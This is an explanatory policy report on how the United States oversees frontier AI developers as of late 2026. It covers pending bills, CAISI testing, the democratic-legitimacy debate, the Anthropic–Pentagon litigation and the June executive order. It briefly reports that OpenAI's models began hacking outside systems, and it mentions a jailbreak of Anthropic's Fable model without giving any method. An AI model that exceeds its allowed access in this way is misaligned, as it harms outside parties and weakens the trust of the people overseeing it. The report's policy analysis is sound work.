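# A Public Framework for Advanced AI and Democratic Oversight of Private Developers

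## What is meant by a public framework for advanced AI?

A public framework for advanced AI is a set of rules that a legislature enacts for the companies building the most capable AI systems. The rules specify which companies and models are covered, what those companies must do, who checks compliance and enforces the rules, and how anyone can challenge a decision. As of December 2026, the United States has no such comprehensive statute, though members of Congress have written several bills that would create one.

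Advanced AI here refers to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These models can write software, answer research questions and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train them. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, and Microsoft, Meta and xAI also train large models. The bills in Congress on frontier models deal mainly with catastrophic risk, a narrow class of very severe harms from cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of human control over an AI system.

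### What Congress can see from outside

The private companies that develop frontier AI models own them, employ the people who understand them and decide when to release them. The U.S. government owned the wartime atomic bomb project, but it does not own any frontier models, so Congress cannot learn how they behave by asking the government's own engineers.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican behind much of the House's AI legislation, worries that rising computing costs will mean advanced research happens only "behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The remedy he offered was a shared computing facility for universities, which would give outsiders their own models to study but would not let them see inside the companies.

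Most public evidence about a model's safety therefore comes from its maker. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published lists of vulnerabilities that a British government institute found in their models, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*. But the institute had no regulatory power to demand access.

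The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, compare foreign models with American ones, and draft voluntary guidelines. By May 2026 they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the models can do without them. Companies take part voluntarily, and Transformer found that neither they nor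 the rest of government are legally obliged to heed the results.

CAISI is also small. Congress gives it $10 million a year, though Transformer puts its 2026 budget at about $15 million by counting half of a two-year federal loan. The British institute's budget is almost six times CAISI's in that article and about eight times in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, probably because the two use different figures for CAISI. By October 2026 the administration had renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The older abbreviation is still common in discussion of the bills.

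### The parts of a framework

A complete framework has eight parts: scope, duties, a standard-setter, checking, a power to stop, penalties, appeal and revision. Drafters can develop some parts fully and others barely, so two bills for "oversight of frontier AI" may have little in common.

A framework's scope is the set of developers its rules cover. Lawmakers can define it by the computation used in training, the developer's revenue or the model's capabilities, but each criterion has a weakness. A computation threshold misses a strong model whose developer found a way to train it with less computation, and a revenue threshold misses a well-funded start-up that has nothing to sell yet. A capability threshold requires someone to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

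Duties are what a covered developer must do. Light duties include publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents, while a heavy one would be meeting a fixed safety standard before release. Congress can write the detailed standards into the statute, or it can hand the job to an agency or a private body, which lawyers call delegation. The practical case for delegating much of this work is strong because AI testing methods change within months, and statutes usually stay the same for years.

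Checking is a separate job from setting standards, although one body may do both. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does both for cars. It crash-tests vehicles with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. Most of the AI bills would instead have the government license private bodies, known as independent verification organizations, to assess developers. Whether developers must act on an assessment matters as much as who conducts it. The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, would have required frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

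The power to stop is the authority to forbid a release or order a model withdrawn. Its strictest form is licensing, where nobody may release a model until a public authority approves it. The framework's drafters have to decide what evidence justifies a stop and how long it can last. Penalties, such as fines or liability to people harmed, apply when a developer breaks the rules. Appeal lets the developer contest a decision, usually in court, and some statutes also let outsiders sue a regulator that does too little. Revision is the process for changing thresholds and tests as the technology changes, through agency updates, scheduled reviews or an expiry date that forces Congress to reconsider the law.

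One of these parts can exist without the others. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, using export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes. Transformer traced the decision to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, in which CAISI's testing seems to have had little effect. The department had the power to stop the models but no published standard for using that power on AI models.

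### Oversight, orders and promises

Oversight means watching how someone uses power and correcting it when it goes wrong. A legislature can carry out oversight with or without a framework, but a framework changes what the overseer can hold people to.

Two episodes from 2026 show why a basis in statute matters. In early December members of both chambers questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, over the alleged diversion of its chips to China, and subpoenas for the company's board looked likely. Export law already governs such sales, so lawmakers could ask whether anyone had broken it. The other episode began in June, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking that publication resume (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research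 on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and others in Congress took the matter up in August. In November ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research, although NIST has posted notices on Chinese models and some draft guidance since June. CAISI's functions have no basis in statute, so Budd could ask for publication but could not invoke any legal duty to publish.

Several other instruments resemble a public framework and are often called one. They differ in who adopts them, whom they bind and how easily they can be withdrawn.

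| Instrument | Who adopts it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Everyone within its scope | A later Congress; courts, if it is unconstitutional |
| Agency rule | An agency, using power from a statute | Everyone within its scope | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; courts |
| Executive order | The president | Chiefly federal agencies | Any later president; Congress; courts |
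| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's request | Nobody, as a rule, in law | Any company that walks away |
| Company policy | The developer's management | The developer's own staff | The same management |

An executive order can change what government agencies do quickly. In *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, Dinner (2026) found from internal documents and recordings that NASA's leadership pressed staff to speed up changes to the agency's communications and digital systems after Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Using an executive order to direct a private company is harder, because the president needs authority from the Constitution or an existing statute.

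Voluntary commitments apply to AI companies, but the companies set the terms. In September 2026 Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the result. The White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, but no comprehensive statute backs that deadline. A company's own policy is an even weaker public instrument, however good its contents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous, but Anthropic can rewrite it.

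### How a bill becomes law

The textbook legislative sequence is still the place to start, although the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) warns that the process is "rarely predictable" and that many bills do not follow that sequence.

Obernolte and Trahan (2026) published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft, which sponsors of a complicated bill sometimes release before introducing it. They left the bill number and purpose blank. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte explained in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the aim was to collect comments from experts, affected groups and the public. By August the two sponsors had reworked the frontier-model material into a bill and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act.

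Once a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, and most bills go no further. The committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. In June 2026 the House Science Committee marked up a bill by Obernolte that would write CAISI into law, and approved it unanimously. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributed the withdrawal to a House rule against authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The authorization would only permit the spending, because Congress provides the money in separate appropriations bills.

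The majority party controls the committee's agenda. At the same markup, Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centers if she offered an amendment on the centers' effects on nearby communities, and she did not offer it.

A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor, which party leaders largely control. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, but senators can prolong debate indefinitely, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes. Forty-one senators can therefore block most legislation. A special procedure for budget bills avoids the 60-vote requirement, but safety duties for AI companies would be unlikely to qualify.

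Both chambers must then approve identical text. The president can sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If Congress is in session and the president does nothing for ten days, the bill becomes law, as Heitshusen, Manning and Hutchinson show in a chart for the Congressional Research Service. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end of it lapses and has to start again.

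### From statute to binding rule

A statute often changes little when it is signed, because where Congress has delegated the details, an agency still has to write them, usually under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and invites comments from the public. It must consider the comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final rule, which ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days later and then has the force of law. A company that objects can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency went beyond the statute or acted without adequate reasons. The whole process commonly takes more than a year for a contested rule.

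A document can go through public comment without becoming a binding rule. In November 2026 CAISI published a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI, and opened it to comment until February 22, 2027. The final version will be a statement of best practice that developers can legally ignore, even though the numbered draft and closing date resemble rulemaking. It could become binding only if Congress first gave CAISI or another agency the power to make it so.

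This arrangement has built-in delays. For example, most measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the newest congressional proposals, would take effect only 18 months after it becomes law.

### The position in December 2026

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but few amount to a framework in the sense used here. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills for frontier models: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

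Knapp (2026) argues in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that developers lack clear legal obligations, agencies lack formal direction and the public cannot easily tell who is responsible. Knapp discloses working for a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. The complaint is a fair description of federal law but less so of the country as a whole, because California already requires frontier developers to make safety disclosures and report incidents, as Knapp notes.

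The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its unfinished bills expire then. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), so they will choose the next committee chairs and decide which AI bills get a markup. A partial election-night count in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave them 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, including two held by independents. On those numbers, a united party would need seven Republican senators to end debate on a bill, which would then need Trump's signature. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. Overriding a veto would take 14 Republican senators and 70 House Republicans if every member voted. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress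 Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats the threat of a veto as a reason to write a lighter bill.

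## Why might democratic oversight require a public framework first?

Supporters of the frontier bills often claim that a statute is necessary for legitimate oversight of AI developers, not just useful. In their view, nobody has the right to oversee developers until a legislature has set public rules, even if they already have the power to do so and use it well. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) describes a popular version of this argument. During the 2024 Democratic convention, an advocacy group drove around a billboard that read "Sam Altman is not Uncle Sam". The group asked for a federal agency that would answer to Congress rather than company chiefs such as Altman, who runs OpenAI.

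The full argument has more steps than its advocates usually spell out:

1. Frontier developers make decisions that affect almost everyone, and most people have no control over those decisions.
2. Anyone who holds that kind of power over others needs their authorization and must be accountable to them.
3. Accountability needs a published standard by which to judge what the power-holder did.
4. Only a legislature can supply such a standard with authority over every company it covers.

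If all four are true, democratic oversight of these companies has to begin with a public framework. They are not equally secure.

### Power without authorization

The philosopher Seth Lazar defines power as the ability to shape another person's prospects, options and attitudes when that person cannot do the same in return. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), he gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use when deciding whether to hold defendants before trial. In many jurisdictions, people could once influence bail decisions only through legislation or the courts. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS can influence them by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. A frontier developer has even wider reach, because a change in what its model refuses to do applies to every user at once.

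In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) infer that AI should "arguably" be under democratic control because it affects everyone. They are right to hedge, because a supermarket chain that closes a store affects a whole town, yet few people think the town should get a vote. The inference also supports more than oversight by Congress, since American models affect people all over the world who cannot vote in American elections. The first premise is most convincing in a narrower form, that developers expose people to serious risks they never accepted and cannot escape by choosing another product. This version fits catastrophic risk well but hardly applies to a disappointing chatbot.

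An obvious objection to the second premise is that a developer using its power wisely should not also need permission. Philosophers disagree about this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* treats it as an open question whether legitimacy depends on procedures, results or both, and whether it requires democracy.

Scholars of the European Union distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), separated input legitimacy, which comes from responding to what citizens want, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems effectively. Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open, competent and accountable. A private AI developer with an excellent safety team can claim some output legitimacy,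 and it gains some throughput legitimacy if it publishes its tests and lets outsiders check them. It has almost no input legitimacy, because the public did not choose its managers and cannot remove them. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, criticize writing on AI governance for often considering only outcomes and neglecting procedure.

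Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another by being able to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never do so. The servant of a kind master still depends on the master staying kind. On this account, good behavior by Anthropic might not be enough. Its power to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy whenever it likes matters even if it never weakens the policy, and the remedy is a check that the company cannot remove.

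Lazar reaches a similar conclusion by separating how people use power from who has the right to use it. Even competent people who follow fair procedures need authorization, normally through a democratic process. But Lazar allows that someone without authority may be justified in stopping authorized people who are set on a seriously wrong course. So the second premise is better read as a strong presumption than as an absolute rule.

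In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) would take the premise further than the frontier bills do. Their "power-sharing liberalism" treats political participation as part of a good life, and they want AI governance to promote human flourishing as well as punish harm. By that standard, a statute limited to catastrophic risk leaves out most of what the public ought to decide.

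### From a published standard to a legislature

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal theorist Lon Fuller imagined a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight different ways. His failures include deciding cases without general rules, keeping rules secret and changing them after the fact. Fuller concluded that rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and that officials must apply them as announced. Rex's subjects can obey an order, but they cannot plan ahead to stay out of trouble, and onlookers cannot tell whether Rex treated them fairly.

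The third premise therefore protects developers as well as the public. The Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable without a published standard, so Anthropic could not have known in advance what would satisfy the department, and voters had little basis for judging whether it had acted well. Lazar calls the second requirement "publicity", meaning that the people who authorize power must be able to find out whether those who hold it are using it properly.

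Publication alone does not show why a legislature is needed, however, because companies also publish their safety policies and courts publish their opinions. The argument for a legislature therefore depends on the fourth premise. The case for that premise is that a statute binds even companies that never agreed to it, and is passed by recorded votes of legislators whom the public can remove. A president is also elected, but cannot simply order private firms to comply.

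In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, the philosopher Buchanan (2002) argues that where democratic authorization of political power is possible, only a democratic government can be legitimate. This supports giving authority to the public rather than the companies, but it gives no reason to prefer Congress to the executive or to the states. California also has an elected legislature, and its law already binds frontier developers. Even if all four premises hold, they do not show that the framework must be federal.

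### How strong is "require"?

People who call a public framework a precondition for democratic oversight may mean that it is logically necessary, so that no oversight could count as legitimate and democratic without one. A single counterexample would refute that claim. They may instead mean that it is practically necessary, because other arrangements could work in principle but fall short with the companies and institutions the United States has. Evidence can support or weaken this claim. Or they may mean only that a framework would help. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it gives no reason to enact the framework first.

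The objections below do most damage to the logical claim. The practical claim survives several of them, though with qualifications.

### Courts, lawsuits and hearings

Americans already oversee many companies without a special statute for each product. Under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, an injured person can sue, and a jury decides whether the company took reasonable care. Judges developed that standard case by case, and legislatures can change it. Lawsuits can also uncover information about a company. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, describes how litigation against Meta uncovered an internal memo acknowledging that its product exploits psychological weaknesses, and revealed that the company had ended a study after people who took a week off Facebook reported feeling less depressed. Congressional committees can also expose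 a company's conduct by holding hearings and issuing subpoenas.

Democratic oversight does not logically require a public framework first, because an AI developer that pays damages for negligence has been held to account by any ordinary standard. The court that decides the case is a public body, it gives reasons, and the losing side can appeal.

A lawsuit normally follows the injury, the claimant has to show that a particular developer caused it, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. The "reasonable care" standard also gives developers little guidance on which tests to run before releasing a new kind of model. MacCleery values the evidence that trials bring out but does not treat them as a substitute for statutes. After defective Firestone tires caused fatal crashes in Ford vehicles, she worked with Congress on a law that made companies report deaths and injuries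 so that regulators could spot a pattern early. A committee can embarrass a company at a hearing but cannot fine it. The courts may handle ordinary injuries well enough, so the practical case for a framework is much stronger for rare and very large harms.

### Private governance

Another objection is that private bodies could oversee developers better than a slow government could. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out one version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk. It would license private regulators to achieve them and require each developer to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the license of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

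Having developers hire licensed private regulators is a serious alternative to detailed government rules, but it still needs a public framework. Somebody has to set the required outcomes, license the regulators and require developers to hire them, and a legislature is the obvious candidate. If hiring one were voluntary, a developer could choose the most lenient regulator or none.

*A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) comes closer to doing without a statute. Based on 49 interviews with industry leaders, policymakers and congressional staff, and an analysis of 150 AI bills, it proposes that government, industry and civil society set standards together and that a market of independent auditors check compliance. Certified companies could earn benefits such as faster regulatory treatment. Carvão, Atir and Ancheva call the model "extra-regulatory" and do not ask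 for any particular legislation, but it starts with a policy goal from the executive or the legislature and relies on legislatures and courts to settle who is liable for harm. They concede that the audit market does not exist yet, and they worry about "audit and process theater". Some industry interviewees admitted privately that voluntary commitments would not prevent harmful uses.

Private governance can still contribute a good deal. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal accept that companies may strengthen accountability and transparency, but argue that companies lack the right kind of authority to make AI governance democratic. In Schmidt's terms, a good private scheme can supply throughput and output legitimacy, but its input legitimacy has to come from elsewhere.

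### An unrepresentative Congress and premature rules

The fourth premise assumes that a legislature represents the public. MacCleery doubts that Congress does, citing a *New York Times* analysis that found 300 billionaires and their immediate families gave 19 percent of all contributions in the 2024 federal elections. The Senate also gives Wyoming as many votes as California. If wealthy donors and companies shape a statute, it could give the industry's preferences the appearance of democratic approval and override stricter state laws.

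Defenders of legislation can answer that Congress need only represent people better than the alternatives do. Voters can replace House members every two years but can't replace a company's chief executive. I think that answer is right, but it supports only the claim that a statute is necessary, not that any given statute is good enough. A bill that companies wrote for themselves would satisfy the fourth premise but fail the second.

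A different danger is that legislators who act early may write today's misunderstandings into law. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that nobody knows enough to control a young technology well, but that by the time its harms are clear, it is hard to change. Congress can reduce the risk of early mistakes by giving rules an expiry date, or by starting with duties such as incident reporting, which produce knowledge and depend less on technical guesses. Waiting also carries a risk, because companies and agencies settle into habits that a later statute would have to undo. The danger of acting early therefore supports keeping a first framework modest rather than having none.

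### Public boards and citizens' assemblies

Some critics think a regulatory statute is not enough. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), the AI plan of Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, would have the public appoint or elect a majority of the board at every frontier company. It also backs Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to transfer half the equity of the largest AI companies to public ownership. Public directors would see internal information that regulators might never know to request, and they could stop a release before the company broke any rule.

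The plan's precedents are weaker than claimed. Norway's influence over the energy company Equinor comes from owning about two-thirds of its shares, and the Federal Reserve's governors appoint only three of the nine directors at each regional Reserve Bank. A government that profits from a company may also regulate it less strictly. Shareholders are unlikely to give up a majority of board seats voluntarily, so public control on this scale would itself need a statute. Although the proposal challenges the idea that a regulatory framework is sufficient, it does not weaken the view that legislation must come first.

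Citizens' assemblies can involve the public between elections. Belgium brought together 60 residents chosen by lot in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. They met over three weekends, heard from experts and gave policymakers non-binding recommendations on AI.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger online exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Their principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on language and mathematics. The exercise was closer to a survey with voting than to an assembly, since participants did not deliberate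 face to face, and Anthropic decided what to do with the results. Both exercises show that ordinary people can give usable advice on AI, but neither gave them any power to enforce it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Both sides of a 2026 dispute used these arguments. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall it told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

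Under Secretary Emil Michael's argument for the department was close to the fourth premise. He told reporters that no company could "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", and that doing so would be "not democratic" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Michael argued that surveillance law had already been through the democratic process and that the department had its own longstanding rules on autonomous weapons.

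Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also appealed to democracy. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he agreed that the department makes military decisions, but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Where such surveillance was legal, he wrote, the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he added that the two limits covered broad areas of use and gave the company no say over operations.

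The two sides were closer on substance than their language suggested. DW reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But if Amodei was right about purchased records, "all lawful uses" could include much of what most people would call mass surveillance. The two sides disagreed mostly about who should set limits on uses that the law didn't clearly address.

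On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

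The company sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and it got opposite results. In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and violated the procurement statute, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that the judge had discounted the uncertainty the military faces when a critical vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

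In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

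Each side's appeal to democracy was partly sound. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) describes the original quarrel as a procurement disagreement, in which a company may decline to sell and the government may buy elsewhere. Lazar's theory allows for this, since some decisions properly belong to one party alone. The company's position would be harder to defend if every capable developer imposed the same limits, because a handful of executives would then be setting national policy, as Michael rightly worried. But the department went well beyond buying elsewhere, and on autonomous weapons it was defending rules it had largely written for itself. Its directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining them, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out.

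The litigation supports the practical claim for a framework better than the logical one. Judges did oversee the government's conduct, and in California they constrained it. But they were deciding whether officials had used procurement law properly, so their rulings did not settle whether the military may use AI to analyze purchased records about Americans, or how much human control a weapon needs. Public seats on Anthropic's board would not obviously have settled those questions any better, because if the administration had appointed the directors, it might have removed the limits.

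Castro argues that Congress should set the boundaries by statute, and Congress has begun to do so. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or shut them down. It would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association found the bill less specific about domestic surveillance than several other Democratic proposals, so it would do less to resolve the part of the dispute where Anthropic appealed most to democratic values. By mid-October the full House had passed its own defense bill, while *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still used the committee's text for the Senate.

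## Who sets the rules for AI developers while Congress has not?

Without a federal statute, the national rules for frontier developers come from the developers themselves and from the president and the officials who answer to him. States legislate too, although in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge their AI laws.

### Company policies and what follows a breach

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy for their frontier models, and the policies are similar. Each company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. It tests new models for those abilities and promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level.

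Developers also write "constitutions" or "model specifications", which they use in training to shape a model's behavior. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* quotes a rule that prohibits a model from ever giving serious help to people seeking weapons that could cause mass casualties. But developers also use these documents to try to instill something like good character, which LawAI thinks a general law could not usefully define. A company can therefore regulate its own model in finer detail than a legislature could.

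The company can also change its own rules. Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve changes, which may slow a hasty executive but gives outsiders no vote. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That is understandable when companies are racing each other, but it lets the least careful competitor influence everyone else's standards.

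A developer that breaks its own policy answers mostly to itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, managers decided how much weight the warnings carried. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company for deceiving consumers, investors can sue over false statements in a share offering, and California requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. These indirect remedies penalize broken promises but don't stop a company from promising less next time.

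Developers have also made promises to the government. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The institute cites a proposal by Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Kevin Frazier that developers share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. This would give the government time to prepare and need no new law, but a developer that didn't share its model early would break no rule.

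By May 2026 the White House was considering a firmer approach. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, called this a recognition that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

### The June order

The executive branch took six notable steps between June and December 2026 and is known to have cited a specific statute for only one.

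| Date | Step | Legal authority claimed | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive order on pre-release access | The president's general powers; no specific statute | Yes, but the benchmark is classified |
| June 12 | Letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | Only because Bloomberg published it |
| June 26 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None cited; the government made a request | No |
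| August 1 | Framework for pre-release review | The June order; any further basis undisclosed | No |
| September 29 | White House Accord | None; the companies signed voluntarily | Yes |
| December 3 | Deadlines under the Accord | None; the companies agreed to them | Yes |

The June order grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, an ability that helps attackers as well as defenders. Trump called off a signing planned for May 21, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying he didn't want to do anything that might "get in the way" of the American lead in AI. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the May draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, while the version he signed in June allowed no more than 30.

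The White House's signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several departments to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model with dangerous biological abilities could go unreviewed.

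Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, although press reports often described them as a review before public release. The order neither defines those partners nor sets a date by which everyone else gets the model, so a favored group could in theory keep it to themselves indefinitely.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security notes that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. But developers had practical reasons to take part. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that a company must ask to find out whether a classified benchmark covers its model, and that a say in who gets early access is a competitive asset. Reddy also considers that developers might decline,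 betting that the government will not escalate, but that bet looked much worse ten days after the signing.

### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Lutnick, that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

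Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pieces together the reasons from Axios' reporting. Amazon had apparently told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards, or jailbreak, that might expose its hacking abilities. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. An unnamed official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Transformer infers that officials wanted Fable off the market for Americans too, and that they used export law because it was available.

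The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that law was an awkward fit. The department used an "is informed" notice, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by parties from listed countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners and identified no such use. The department also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

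It is harder to say whether someone who types a prompt into a model has received an export at all. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only an answer, not the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The department previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

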